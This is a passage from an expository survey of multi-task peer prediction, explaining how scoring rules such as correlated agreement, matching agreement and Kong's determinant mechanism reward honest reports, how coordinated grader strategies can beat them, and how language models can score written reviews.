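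One version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 mechanism already included part of this idea. The scorer uses all of an agent's other reports to estimate the penalty, so the agent and its peer can have only the bonus task in common. Ann then never sees Bob's penalty tasks. Shnayder and colleagues' example lacked this protection because all three tasks were shared, but that didn't matter as long as strategies were consistent.

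The rule works only if the client hands out batches of work that partly overlap. If a teacher gives every student the same five essays, there is no essay that only the peer has graded, so the scorer can't apply the rule.

### What the separate shuffle does

Unseen penalty tasks stop Ann from exploiting an honest Bob. The shuffle stops them from profiting by agreeing on a pattern, such as "spam" on odd-numbered posts and "harmless" on even-numbered ones. If both received the posts in the same order, this pattern would earn about 0.5 per bonus task, well above the 0.29 for honest work, but it earns zero when the posts are shuffled separately for each of them.

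Zhang and Schoenebeck proved that, under their rule, an agent gains nothing by considering which of the other tasks produced which signal. For any strategy, there is one with the same expected payment in which the report on a task depends only on the signal for that task and on how many times each signal occurred elsewhere in the batch. With ten yes/no tasks, such a strategy only has to specify how likely the agent is to report "yes" after a "yes" or a "no" signal, for each possible number of "yes" signals on the other nine tasks. That takes twenty probabilities, far fewer than a general joint-task strategy needs.

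### The theorem

Take any mechanism that scores a pair of bonus reports, subtracts a score for a pair of penalty reports, and is informed truthful as long as agents use consistent strategies. Zhang and Schoenebeck's theorem says that if the scorer moves its scoring table to the new selection rule, two things hold:

- The mechanism is still informed truthful against consistent strategies.
- Honesty is a best response to an honest peer among all strategies, including joint-task ones. Zhang and Schoenebeck call this property *omni-truthful*.

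The first part follows because an agent with one rule for all tasks has the same distribution of reports on every task. The average is therefore the same whether the scorer takes Ann's penalty report from a separate task or reuses her bonus report.

The second part holds Ann's signals on all her other tasks fixed. Her strategy then reduces to a single rule that turns her signal on the bonus task into a report. The fixed signals carry no information about Bob's reports on either of the two tasks that count, so she earns what she would earn if she used this rule on every task. The original guarantee shows that no such rule earns more than honest reporting. This is true for every possible set of other signals, and therefore on average.

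The theorem covers Dasgupta and Ghosh's score and correlated agreement, but not Kong's determinant mechanism, which doesn't score reports one pair at a time. It also applies only when a single agent deviates while all the others report honestly.

### When both agents adjust their reports

Bob, unlike Ann, has seen both of the tasks that determine her payment, so the trick that no longer works for Ann still works if Bob does it for her. Suppose each moderator has two posts, one of them shared. Ann is honest, and Bob changes a threat to "harmless" if his other post is spam, and to "spam" if his other post is harmless. Ann's average payment rises from 0.29 to 0.3025, which she could reach on her own before the repair. If both moderators use Bob's strategy, each earns about 0.303.

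So the repaired version of correlated agreement is omni-truthful, but agents can still score higher by jointly departing from honesty than by all reporting honestly. Zhang and Schoenebeck replaced the scoring table to rule that out as well.

Their *matching agreement* mechanism keeps the new selection rule and looks at all three reports together. Let $i$ be Ann's report on the bonus task, $j$ Bob's report on the same task, and $k$ Bob's report on the penalty task. With $J_{ij}$ for the joint probability of two signals on one task and $M_k$ for the overall probability that Bob sees $k$, the mechanism uses a three-way matrix

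$$\Gamma_{ijk}=J_{ij}M_k-J_{ik}M_j.$$

The first product is the probability of these signals if $i$ and $j$ come from the same task and $k$ from another. The second is their probability if $i$ and $k$ come from the same task and $j$ from another. Ann receives 1 if the entry is positive, −1 if negative, and 0 if zero. Dividing the entry by $M_jM_k$ shows that she receives 1 when her answer is more common on tasks where Bob sees $j$ than on tasks where he sees $k$.

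Suppose Ann reports "harmless", and Bob reports "threat" on the bonus post and "spam" on the penalty post. Correlated agreement gives Ann a score of 0 because no two reports match. Matching agreement gives her 1 because she finds 45% of Bob's "threat" posts harmless but only about 16% of his "spam" posts. If Bob had reported "harmless" on the penalty post, she would score −1, because she finds 78% of his "harmless" posts harmless.

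### Why no joint strategy pays more

The proof depends on swapping the roles of Bob's two tasks. Fix Ann's signal $i$ on the bonus task, and suppose that Bob sees $j$ on one of his two tasks and $k$ on the other. Bob can't tell which of them is the bonus task, so he makes the same pair of reports either way. Only the reports' roles in the formula change, and this changes the sign of the score because $\Gamma_{ijk}=-\Gamma_{ikj}$.

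The first case has probability $J_{ij}M_k$ and the second $J_{ik}M_j$. Adding them with opposite signs leaves $\Gamma_{ijk}$ multiplied by a score of 1, 0 or −1. Whatever rules the two agents use, that product can't exceed $|\Gamma_{ijk}|$. Honest reports reach this limit for every combination of signals, because the score then has the same sign as the entry. Summing over all combinations, and halving because each pair of Bob's signals appears twice, gives the most that any pair of strategies can earn:

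$$E\le\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}|\Gamma_{ijk}|.$$

Correlated agreement under the new selection rule has the same symmetry, but honest reports don't reach the limit. When Ann reports "harmless" and Bob reports "threat" and "spam", the combination carries information about which posts belong together. Matching agreement pays honest agents for that information, but correlated agreement doesn't. Bob can collect the missing payment by changing "threat" to "harmless", which creates a match with Ann.

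In the example, honest moderators earn 0.313 under matching agreement. If Bob changes his threats as before, Ann's average falls to 0.302.

If either agent ignores its signals, the average score is zero. When Ann ignores hers, the score no longer depends on $i$, and summing $\Gamma_{ijk}$ over $i$ gives $M_jM_k-M_kM_j=0$. When Bob ignores his, the score no longer depends on $j$ and $k$, and the positive and negative entries of $\Gamma$ cancel. Honest reporting has a positive average score whenever the signals are correlated. Matching agreement is therefore informed truthful even when agents can use joint-task strategies.

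### How many tasks it takes

With a known matrix, two tasks are enough to compute a payment. A scorer who doesn't know the matrix can estimate it from the reports. The number of tasks that suffices grows at the same rate as for correlated agreement, as long as the shared tasks remain a fixed fraction of the total. The three-way matrix $\Gamma$ doesn't raise this rate because it contains only joint probabilities for pairs of signals and the overall frequency of each signal, which the scorer of correlated agreement has to estimate anyway. The guarantee now also covers joint-task strategies.

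Agents can't gain by distorting the estimate. Swapping $j$ and $k$ changes the sign of any matrix that the scorer computes from the formula, so the upper limit above applies to it too. Some mistakes also matter less than others. In the example, Ann sees threats on 8.75% of the posts that Bob considers spam and on 9% of those he considers harmless. A scorer would need a very large sample to get the sign of that difference right, but getting it wrong lowers honest moderators' average score by only 0.001.

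Research on reducing the number of tasks has mostly assumed consistent strategies. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* treats matching agreement as an extension of correlated agreement, but its own model gives each agent one rule from signals to reports. Aznag and colleagues also assume strategies that are fixed across tasks, and Kong's 2026 paper on task limits explicitly makes no claim about strategies that use the entire list of signals. Kong's minimum number of tasks still holds when agents can use joint-task strategies, because a mechanism that withstands all of these must also withstand the consistent ones. But each guarantee that a particular mechanism rewards honesty needs a new proof for this setting.

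### What the agents must not know

Both of Zhang and Schoenebeck's results still require independent tasks. If Ann's posts and the penalty post come from the same heated thread, she can learn something about a post she hasn't seen from the threats in those she has, and can again predict Bob's penalty report. Zhang and Schoenebeck leave open whether their approach can help with correlated tasks.

They also assume that agents can't tell tasks apart except by their signals. The shuffle hides only a post's position, so if both moderators can see when each post went up, they can agree to call morning posts spam and afternoon posts harmless. They will then match on every shared post, whatever the order, but on only about half of the comparisons between different posts.

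## Answer patterns laid across a batch

Matching agreement resists joint-task strategies, but it requires the scorer to know or estimate a matrix of signal probabilities. Kong's 2019 mechanism needs no such matrix, and its guarantees are exact with as few as four yes/no tasks. Because it scores the batch as a whole, agents have a reason to consider the pattern of their answers across tasks.

### The determinant mechanism

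Suppose each task has $C$ possible answers and two agents do the same tasks, at least $2C$ of them.

1. The scorer splits the tasks into two blocks of at least $C$ tasks each.
2. For each block, the scorer fills in a $C\times C$ matrix. The entry in row $c$ and column $c'$ is the number of tasks on which Ann reported $c$ and Bob reported $c'$.
3. The scorer pays each agent the product of the two determinants, $\det M_1\cdot\det M_2$.

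With more than two agents, each one receives the sum of these products over all its peers.

On a block of two yes/no tasks, the determinant is 0 unless each agent gave one "yes" and one "no". In that case, it is 1 if the agents agreed on both tasks and −1 if they disagreed on both.

The two workers from earlier, who are each right 80% of the time on evenly split images, give each matching pair of answers with probability 0.34 and each mismatched pair with probability 0.16. A block's determinant is 1 with probability 2 × 0.34², or about 0.231, and −1 with probability 2 × 0.16², or about 0.051, so it averages 0.18. The blocks are independent, so the average payment is 0.18², or about 0.032. About 8% of batches pay 1 or −1, and the rest pay nothing.

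If Bob reverses all his answers, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. An honest Ann still averages 0.032, whereas she would lose 0.18 per bonus task under correlated agreement with known signs. Kong illustrates this with two agents who tend to disagree on eleven yes/no questions. Their determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24.

### Why garbling lowers the payment

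Let $U$ be the matrix of joint probabilities for Ann's and Bob's answers. If the answers are unrelated, every row of $U$ is a multiple of the same row, so the determinant is zero. For two possible answers,

$$\det U=\Pr[\text{yes, yes}]\Pr[\text{no, no}]-\Pr[\text{yes, no}]\Pr[\text{no, yes}],$$

which is 0.09 for the two workers.

A consistent strategy multiplies $U$ by a matrix $S$ whose entries are the probabilities of each report given each signal. The new determinant is therefore $\det S\cdot\det U$. The probabilities for any one signal sum to 1, so they form a vector of length at most 1. The absolute value of $\det S$ is the volume these vectors span, which is at most 1. It equals 1 only if each signal always leads to its own distinct report, as under honest reporting or a relabelling.

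For yes/no tasks, $\det S=a-b$, where $a$ is Ann's chance of reporting "yes" after a "yes" signal and $b$ is her chance of doing so after a "no" signal. Her strategy therefore multiplies her average payment by $(a-b)^2$. If she tosses a coin whenever she sees "no", she gets a quarter of the average payment she would get by being honest, and if she always says "yes", she gets nothing. This factor is the same whatever consistent strategy Bob uses, so the mechanism is dominantly truthful among such strategies. Bob's garbling also shrinks the determinant, so no pair of consistent strategies earns more than honesty, and the mechanism is also informed truthful.

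It also breaks one of the ties that correlated agreement left. Workers who label both apes and monkeys "ape" leave the "monkey" row of their matrix empty, so its determinant is zero. Workers who swap the two labels still earn as much as honest workers. The drawback is that the payments are very small. With six animal photos, honest workers earn an average of only about 0.0006, on a scale from −1 to 1.

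Kong also used the multiplication rule to rank graders without an answer key. When graders' errors are independent given the true grade, each grader's accuracy is a separate factor in the determinant. With at least three informative graders, the difference between two graders' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how strongly their reports depend on the truth.

### Why 2C tasks suffice

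The scorer sees counts, not probabilities. A determinant is a sum of products, and each product takes one entry from every row and every column. Since a task adds to only one entry of the matrix, each nonzero product draws on $C$ different tasks, and these are independent. The expected determinant of a block with $m$ tasks is therefore exactly proportional to the true one:

$$\mathbb E[\det M]=C!\binom{m}{C}\det U.$$

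For two answers and two tasks the factor is 2, which gives the 0.18 above. A block with fewer than $C$ tasks always has a determinant of zero, because its matrix has too few nonzero entries.

Scoring needs two blocks because the determinant of a single block averages below zero when honest answers are negatively correlated. The product of two independent blocks' determinants averages to the square of $\det U$, which is never negative. Two blocks require $2C$ tasks, or four for yes/no questions and ten for a five-grade scale.

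### Honesty against a consistent peer

This proof multiplies $U$ by a single matrix $S$, so it covers only agents who use the same strategy on every task. The averaging argument of Shnayder and colleagues can't extend it to other agents. In June 2026, Frongillo proved that honesty is still a best response among all joint-task strategies if the other agents' strategies are consistent.

The proof for four tasks looks at one block at a time. Two graders report H (high) or L (low), and $p(s)$ is the chance that Bob reports H on an essay where Ann sees $s$. Because Bob is consistent, this chance is the same on every essay. Suppose Ann sees $s$ and $s'$ on the two essays in a block and reports H and L. The determinant is 1 if Bob also reports H and L, and −1 if he reports L and H, so on average it is

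$$p(s)\big(1-p(s')\big)-\big(1-p(s)\big)p(s')=p(s)-p(s').$$

Reporting L and H gives the negative of this, and two equal reports give zero. If Ann's two signals are equal, the average is zero whatever she reports.

Ann's reports can therefore affect her expected score only if her signals differ within both blocks. In each block, she can then match her reports to her signals or reverse them. If she does the same in both blocks, she earns $(p(H)-p(L))^2$ on average, and if she matches in one and reverses in the other, she earns the negative of that. With 80% accuracy, $p(H)-p(L)$ is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and its square is about 0.13. Her signals differ within both blocks in a quarter of batches, so the average over all batches is again 0.032 when she does the same in both blocks.

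Knowing about the other essays doesn't help Ann, but the theorem doesn't say that honesty always pays strictly more. A grader who dislikes failing everyone may see four bad essays and mark one as good. Her expected payment is zero either way, so the mechanism gives her no incentive to mark all four as bad.

With $C$ answers and blocks of exactly $C$ tasks, Ann's signals must all differ within each block, and so must her reports. Her reports in each block are therefore a reordering of her signals, which is even or odd depending on the number of swaps it takes. Frongillo shows that she earns the maximum whenever the two reorderings are both even or both odd. With three or more answers, many dishonest strategies therefore earn as much as honesty. For example, Ann could report honestly in one block and rotate three grades in the other. In larger blocks, every group of $C$ tasks contributes at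 most one unit to the sum, and honest reporting earns the full unit from every group that can contribute.

The theorem also requires that agents' signals be no finer than the reports they can give. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) show in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that the incentives generally fail when agents can distinguish more than two levels of quality but must report one of two grades.

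### A pattern that pays more than honesty

The guarantee fails if Bob's strategy doesn't have to be consistent across essays. In Frongillo's example, both graders see the same signal on every essay, and H and L are equally likely. Bob ignores the essays and reports H, L, H, L. If Ann reports honestly, she averages zero, because her reports in each block are as likely to reverse his pattern as to match it. If she also reports H, L, H, L, each block has one agreement on H and one on L, so both determinants are 1 and she earns 1 every time.

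Two honest graders earn less, 1/4 on average, because each block pays only if its two essays differ in quality, which happens half the time. So the mechanism is neither dominantly truthful nor informed truthful once agents can use joint-task strategies. The example extends to $C$ answers if both agents report 1, 2, …, $C$ and then repeat the sequence.

Always answering H would earn nothing, because a block pays only if both answers occur in it. Alternating gives the scorer the variety it looks for and makes the two sets of reports agree perfectly. Working out the averages for a longer batch shows how the advantage depends on the quality of honest work:

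| Average payment | Four tasks | Twenty tasks, in blocks of ten |
|---|---|---|
| honest graders with identical signals | 0.25 | 506 |
| honest graders who are right 80% of the time | 0.032 | 66 |
| both report H, L, H, L, … | 1 | 625 |

When graders receive identical signals, the advantage mostly disappears in a longer batch. But graders who make mistakes can still earn more than nine times as much by alternating their answers without reading anything.

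### Whether separate shuffling stops the pattern

Kong's original instructions give each agent the tasks in an independent random order. Frongillo's version omits this step, and the paper has no theorem about it. The definitions are enough to calculate the effect on four yes/no tasks, but the result is unpublished.

If each grader alternates H and L down a separately shuffled list, each grader's two Hs land on a random pair of essays. The payment is nonzero only if both graders have one H in each block. In that case, their orders within each block are equally likely to match or be opposite, independently of the other block. The payment is then 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the pattern earns zero on average.

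The two graders must get the tasks in different orders, because a score that ignores order isn't enough to prevent this kind of gaming. Aznag and colleagues built such a score by averaging the payment over all ways of splitting the batch. In the units used here, a batch of four tasks pays 2/3 if the graders agree on two Hs and two Ls, or disagree twice in each direction. It pays −1/3 if each of the four combinations of reports occurs once, and zero otherwise. For consistent agents, this score has the same average as Kong's payment and a lower variance. But if both graders get the tasks in the same order and report H, L, H, L, they still earn 2/3, compared with 1/4 for honest reporting.

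Separate shuffling also protects against joint-task strategies that use the signals. After the shuffle, Ann can't favour one essay over another that gives her the same signal. If her signals are equal within a block, her two reports are equally likely to come in either order, and the average payment is zero. Only batches with one H signal and one L signal in each block affect the expected payment, and these are all reorderings of each other. Averaged over the shuffle, Ann's strategy therefore has the same effect as honest reporting multiplied by a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and Bob's has a corresponding number $y$. Their expected payment is $xy$ times what honest graders earn, so they can't do better than honesty.

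Honesty still isn't a dominant strategy. Suppose that whenever Bob sees two good and two bad essays, he picks one of each at random and switches their grades. His $y$ is −1/2, so if Ann receives the same signals as Bob and reports honestly, she averages −1/8, while always reporting H would earn her zero. As before, the shuffle fails if both graders can order the essays another way, such as by student number.

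### What the scorer must know to rule out relabelling

The determinant mechanism gives relabelled answers the same score as honest ones, even when the peers are honest. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) asked when a mechanism can be strictly truthful, meaning that honesty scores higher than every other strategy if the peers are honest. They described the scorer's advance knowledge as a set of distributions, any of which might be the true one.

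They show that if two distributions in this set differ only by a relabelling of Ann's answers, no mechanism of any kind is strictly truthful for both. Ann's honest reports under the first distribution look exactly like her relabelled reports under the second, so a payment that favours honesty in one case favours relabelling in the other. For yes/no tasks, knowing that honest graders agree more often than chance rules out the relabelled distribution.

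Zheng and colleagues also fully characterise mechanisms that pay for each report separately, as correlated agreement does. Under these mechanisms, Ann's expected payment for any report is a linear function of her beliefs about Bob's, so straight boundaries divide her possible beliefs into regions, one for each report that could be best. Geometers call such a division a power diagram.

For a yes/no task, the belief is a single number, the chance that Bob says "yes", and the boundary is a cutoff. A single-task mechanism has to fix this cutoff in advance. In the earlier example with violent images, a moderator who saw violence put the chance that the other moderator saw it too at about 33%, and one who saw a clean image put it at about 12%. Output agreement uses a cutoff of 50%, which is too high to separate them. A cutoff of 20% would separate them, but might fail on a batch where half the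 images are violent. With a second task, the cutoff can move with Bob's overall frequency of "yes" answers, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's score sets it equal to that frequency.

In general, a power diagram must separate the beliefs that go with different signals, for every possible frequency of Bob's answers. The numbers that define the diagram's boundaries must also be linear functions, up to a constant, of the probabilities of Bob's reports on the other tasks. If both conditions hold, the scorer can derive a strictly truthful payment rule from the diagram. This model assumes that each report depends only on that task's signal, so the impossibility results carry over to joint-task strategies, but the existence results don't.

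The characterisation also limits what a scorer can ask for. Suppose two agents have signals that are independent given the truth, and the scorer isn't sure how accurate they are. If a restaurant can get three or more possible ratings, a mechanism that pays for each report separately can't elicit only the expected number of stars it deserves. The scorer has to ask for something equivalent to the agent's full probability distribution.

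### How few tasks can work

Aznag and colleagues show why the determinant is hard to avoid for yes/no tasks if garbling must never raise the expected payment and unrelated reports must earn zero on average. The expected payment is a polynomial in the joint probabilities, and it must be zero whenever $\det U$ is zero, so $\det U$ divides it. The expected payment also can't be negative, but $\det U$ can change sign, so the polynomial needs a second factor of $\det U$. Since $(\det U)^2$ has degree four and the polynomial's degree can't exceed the number of tasks, the expected payment with three tasks is always zero.

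With four or five tasks, the expected payment must be a multiple of $(\det U)^2$, so every such mechanism has the same expected payment as Kong's, up to a constant factor. With six, the expected payment can include another factor. Aznag and colleagues give an example that pays more when one answer is rare, which partly offsets the determinant's low payments in that case. If 95% of the images are clean, two workers with 80% accuracy earn an average of about 0.001 on four tasks, compared with 0.032 when half are clean. The six-task measure would raise their pay by about 58% relative to the determinant payment.

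Kong's 2026 paper extends the factorisation to $n$ possible answers, which gives the minimum of $2n$ tasks. *Every* such payment contains the factor $(\det U)^2$, including those built from the further measures in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021). With three or more answers, honest agents can therefore earn nothing on average even though their signals are related. Kong's example is

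$$U=\frac1{18}\begin{pmatrix}3&1&2\\1&3&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The agents tend to agree on the first two answers, but the determinant is zero because the third row is the average of the other two. Making the fixed batch size larger doesn't help, because the squared determinant is still a factor.

### Agents with different numbers of answers

The determinant exists only for a square matrix, so both agents must have the same number of possible answers. Kong proved that no other formula removes this restriction. If Ann rates films from one to five stars and Bob says only whether he liked them, a mechanism with a fixed number of tasks can still reward Bob, but Ann's expected payment must be zero for every distribution of signals.

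The proof starts from an answer that Ann never uses. Suppose she has three possible answers and uses only the first two. If she sometimes replaces the first with the third at random, her expected payment doesn't change, because merging the two answers again undoes the replacement. If the choice between them carried information about Bob's answer, her expected payment would stay the same or rise, whichever way the information pointed. Her expected payment is therefore at a minimum when the choice carries no information, so its slope there is zero.

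A polynomial has no sudden changes of slope, so this remains true as the share of the third answer shrinks to zero. By the same argument, moving probability from the second answer to the first doesn't change the payment either. Once all of it has moved, Ann always gives the same answer and earns zero, so she must have earned zero from the start.

This covers every case in which Bob has only two answers. At most, Ann knows exactly what he will say, and she needs only two answers to report that. Any weaker signal is a garbling of this one, so it can't earn her more than zero. The argument doesn't apply to Shannon's mutual information, which isn't a polynomial, because its slope jumps at the point where an answer goes unused.

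One way around these limits is to guard against fewer kinds of misreporting. Kong gives a four-task payment that works for any numbers of answers and always rewards related signals. If Ann gives different answers on the first two tasks, it pays nothing. Otherwise it adds 1 if Bob's first two reports match, subtracts 2 if his first and third match, and adds 1 if his third and fourth match. An agent can't raise their average payment by relabelling the signals, ignoring them, or randomly mixing such strategies, but they can sometimes raise it by merging answers. In one example with three answers, merging two of them raises the average payment from 1/12 to 1/9.

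Another way is to let the number of tasks vary. Aznag and colleagues describe a payment for Ann that needs three tasks on average, however many answers there are. If Ann and Bob each repeat their first answer on the second task, the scorer keeps giving them tasks until Ann gives her answer again. If this takes $K$ more tasks, she earns $K-1$. Honesty is optimal under consistent strategies. But if Ann's repeated answer was "good", she can then say "bad" ten times before saying "good" again, and earn 10. The longer she continues, the more she earns. A slower version removes this incentive by making the payment independent of the number of tasks, though Aznag and colleagues note that it may still reward other joint-task strategies.

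## Agreement on surface features of the tasks

Graders can see an essay's title, length and layout without reading it. These are *low-effort signals*, features that agents can see with little effort but that the scorer doesn't want them to report. Gao and colleagues point out that restaurant reviewers can judge the decor without eating, and film reviewers can watch just the trailer. Almost none of the guarantees described so far account for such signals.

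### Grading by the alphabet

Suppose that half of a batch of essays are good, and that Ann and Bob each grade 80% of them correctly. If they grade honestly, they earn 0.18 per bonus task under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. Suppose they instead stop reading and answer "yes" whenever the title begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, as half of the titles do. They then match on every shared essay and on half of the comparisons between different essays, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as two graders who read every essay and never made a mistake.

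Shuffling the essays doesn't help, just as it didn't when both moderators could see when each post went up. Taking the penalty report from an essay that Ann hasn't seen doesn't help either, because its title is still equally likely to fall in either half of the alphabet. Matching agreement gives the same scores here, 0.5 for reports based on the alphabet and 0.18 for honest work. The determinant mechanism on four tasks gives 0.25 and 0.032, respectively.

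The alphabet rule is a consistent strategy, except that its input is the essay's title instead of the grader's opinion of the essay. The title is a second signal on which the graders agree perfectly, not a garbled version of that opinion, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit what graders can earn by using the rule.

The feature doesn't have to split the batch evenly. If everyone can see it and it appears on a share $h$ of the essays, reporting it earns $2h(1-h)$, which is more than 0.18 for any share between 10% and 90%. Graders can also create a suitable feature. Gao and colleagues mention hashing, which uses a fixed formula to turn the text of a description into a number that looks random. If graders say "yes" whenever the number is even, they split the batch almost exactly in half.

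### Two impossibility theorems

Gao and colleagues proved that changing the payment formula can't solve this problem. Their theorems cover every detail-free mechanism that works for three or more agents and computes payments from the reports alone. They call a signal elicitable if the mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone reports that signal honestly. One equilibrium *Pareto dominates* another if at least one agent is better off in it and no agent is worse off.

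**Theorem 1.** For every such mechanism, there is a setting with more than one elicitable signal in which the honest equilibrium doesn't Pareto dominate all the others.

Suppose the mechanism can elicit two joint distributions of signals, $F$ and $F'$, and honest reports earn every agent at least as much under $F$ as under $F'$, and earn some agent more. If the quality of the essays follows $F'$ and their titles follow $F$, the graders do better as a group by reporting the titles. The scorer can't correct for this, because nothing in the reports distinguishes this setting from one in which quality follows $F$ and titles follow $F'$. If no two distributions are related in this way, honest reporting never Pareto dominates reporting some other elicitable signal, and the theorem holds in that case too.

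**Theorem 2.** If observing the wanted signal takes effort and observing the other takes none, there is a setting in which every agent is worse off in the honest equilibrium than in another equilibrium.

For the proof, let both signals have the same distribution, so that agent $i$ earns $\pi_i$ by reporting either of them. Observing the wanted signal costs the agent $c_i>0$, which leaves

$$\pi_i-c_i<\pi_i .$$

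For example, Ann and Bob might agree about the handwriting exactly as often as they agree about the essays. Either kind of report then earns 0.18, but judging the handwriting doesn't require reading the essays. A higher multiplier can't fix this, because it raises both payments by the same amount.

Both proofs assume that reporting the title remains an equilibrium when the graders also have opinions of the essays. This holds if titles and quality are unrelated, since Ann then can't use her opinion of an essay to predict how Bob will report its title. For simplicity, the 2016 model assumes that they are unrelated and that graders agree perfectly about the feature. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) published the argument in a journal as *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*. Their 2020 summary under the same title lets the feature carry some information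 about quality, though less than a careful reading does. As a remedy, they favour comparing some reports with a trusted grader's, which they found takes fewer checks without peer prediction than with it.

### Would graders settle on a feature?

The theorems show that bad settings exist for every detail-free mechanism. They don't show how common these settings are, or whether agents in one of them would find the better-paid equilibrium and move to it.

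Ann doesn't gain by switching to titles on her own. If she grades by title while Bob reads the essays, she earns zero instead of 0.18. She also earns zero if she reads the essays and he grades by title. To gain by switching, they have to pick the same feature and agree on which half of the alphabet means "yes", because they would each lose 0.5 if they made opposite choices.

But they don't need everyone to join in. Suppose the scorer pairs Ann with a random classmate, and a share $s$ of the class grades by title while the rest read. Grading by title earns her $0.5s$ on average and reading earns her $0.18(1-s)$. Grading by title earns her more once about 26% of her classmates do it. If we subtract 0.10 from her reading score to account for the effort, the threshold drops to about 12%.

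According to the 2020 summary, students in a large class might be unlikely to agree on one superficial attribute, but they could still arrive at similar grades by combining several, such as length, spelling and vocabulary. In some of the experiments it cites, people reported honestly, while in another they colluded on uninformative reports.

Agents can also converge without planning to collude. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this and expects to be compared with people who don't has a good reason to write "Florida".

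### Paying for what the surface doesn't show

Kong and Schoenebeck propose rewarding a report for the information it gives about a peer's report beyond what the low-effort signals already give. In the simplest case, the scorer groups the essays by the low-effort signal and takes the bonus and penalty tasks from the same group. Among essays with titles in the first half of the alphabet, graders who follow the alphabet rule always say "yes", so they match on different essays as often as on shared ones and earn zero. Honest graders still earn 0.18, because the titles have nothing to do with quality.

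The case is harder when the feature is related to quality. Suppose 80% of the good essays are tidy, 80% of the bad ones are untidy, and everyone can see whether an essay is tidy. Ann and Bob are still right about quality 80% of the time, whether or not the essay is tidy.

| Ann | Bob | Ordinary score | Score within groups of equal tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads | reads | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| reports tidiness | reads | 0.18 | 0 |
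| reports tidiness | reports tidiness | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the ordinary score, Ann now has no reason to read even if Bob does, because tidiness predicts his grades just as well as her reading would. When the score is computed within the groups, graders can earn something only by reading. They earn less than before, because part of what honest graders agreed on could be predicted from tidiness.

The change matters most for a tidy essay that Ann finds bad. Bob is then equally likely to call it good or bad, so under the ordinary score she averages zero whatever she reports. But he calls only 32% of all tidy essays bad. If the penalty task is also a tidy essay, she averages 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 for reporting "bad" and −0.18 for reporting "good".

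Kong and Schoenebeck's general scheme has several levels of effort. For each level $m$, it pays

$$\alpha_m\, I\big(\text{Ann's reports};\ \text{a peer's signal at level } m \,\big|\, \text{peers' signals at lower levels}\big),$$

where the scorer chooses the weights $\alpha_m$. The bar means that the scorer measures the link only among tasks with the same lower-level signals. The version for small batches relies on these assumptions:

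- Tasks are alike in advance.
- An agent who makes more effort also learns what a less diligent agent would see. Someone who has read an essay closely knows whether it is tidy.
- The categorical condition holds at each level, also among tasks with the same lower-level signals.
- An agent's own signal at a level contains everything the agent knows about a peer's signal at that level, once the lower-level signals are fixed.
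- The scorer knows which signals are the cheap ones, and at least two agents per task find the highest level worth the effort at the chosen weights.

Under these assumptions, each agent does best by putting in a worthwhile level of effort and reporting honestly, if the others do the same. This describes one equilibrium and doesn't rule out others in which agents are paid more. The scorer needs no probabilities in advance, but someone has to tell it which signal is which. Because it has this information, Gao and colleagues' argument about indistinguishable signals doesn't apply.

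Kong and Schoenebeck's example shows how little of the ordinary payment can depend on reading the essays. Graders can judge an essay's length perfectly, its writing style with 90% accuracy and its quality with 70% accuracy. Style matches quality in 80% of the essays, and length is unrelated to either. By Shannon's formula, the reports of a grader who checks all three share 0.9305 units of information with a peer's. The reports of a grader who checks only length and style share 0.9190 units, almost 99% as much, and length alone contributes 0.6931 of that.

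Once the peer's length and style signals are fixed, careful readers share 0.0115 units with the peer's quality signal and skimmers share 0.0041. The ratio is now 2.8 to 1, but both amounts are tiny, so the scorer has to magnify them. In the example, two graders can read an essay at a cost of 5 and the other eight at a cost of 10. The cheapest weights that get the first two to read are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for style and almost nothing for length. At those weights, the other eight do best by not working. The large quality weight also magnifies the effect of luck on any single payment.

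The scorer can get the low-effort signals by inviting graders to add what a hastier grader would have said. Kong and Schoenebeck also suggest hiring some people to grade each essay in 15 seconds, or training a program to do it. For large batches, they describe a version that works out the levels from the reports. It groups closely related answers and notes which kinds of answer a grader can supply in addition to their own. Their analysis of this version assumes an unlimited number of tasks.

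None of this helps if the graders coordinate on a feature that the scorer hasn't thought of. Kong and Schoenebeck's example is the third letter of the third word. Careful readers have no reason to notice that letter, so they can't report it as something a hastier grader would see. If graders sort essays by it and it splits each tidiness group evenly, they still earn 0.5 per bonus task, while honest graders now earn only 0.115. The trick becomes worthwhile for Ann once about 19% of her classmates use it, down from 26%. Conditioning on one feature therefore makes coordinating on any omitted feature more attractive relative to honest grading.

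### Written reviews

A written review can show knowledge that a grade can't, but there are too many possible reviews for a scorer to count how often each pair occurs. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model instead. The model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so it can estimate how likely Bob's review is, given Ann's. Ann's score is the logarithm of that probability. This is Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original mechanism, except that the model supplies the distribution the scorer previously needed in advance. It works on a single task.

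Reviewers can earn something under this score by paraphrasing the abstract, because Bob's review is probably about the same topic. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism, which also gives the model a summary of the work under review:

$$\log \Pr{}_{\text{model}}\big[\text{Bob's review}\,\big|\,\text{Ann's review},\ \text{abstract}\big].$$

A review that repeats the abstract now adds nothing to the prediction, but a specific criticism still improves it if Bob makes the same criticism. In one example, GPT-4 praised a paper's "valuable theoretical contribution", while a human reviewer objected that researchers already knew how to learn such functions and cited a textbook exercise.

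The guarantee depends on the quality of the model's predictions. Suppose they are within $\epsilon$ of the true distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and skimming reveals only what is in the abstract. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two reviewers' careful opinions and $\Theta$ is the abstract, a careful, honest review scores at least $I(X;Y\mid\Theta)-\epsilon$ higher on average than a skimmed one, provided the other reviewer is also careful and honest. Lu and colleagues call the assumption about the model's accuracy strong.

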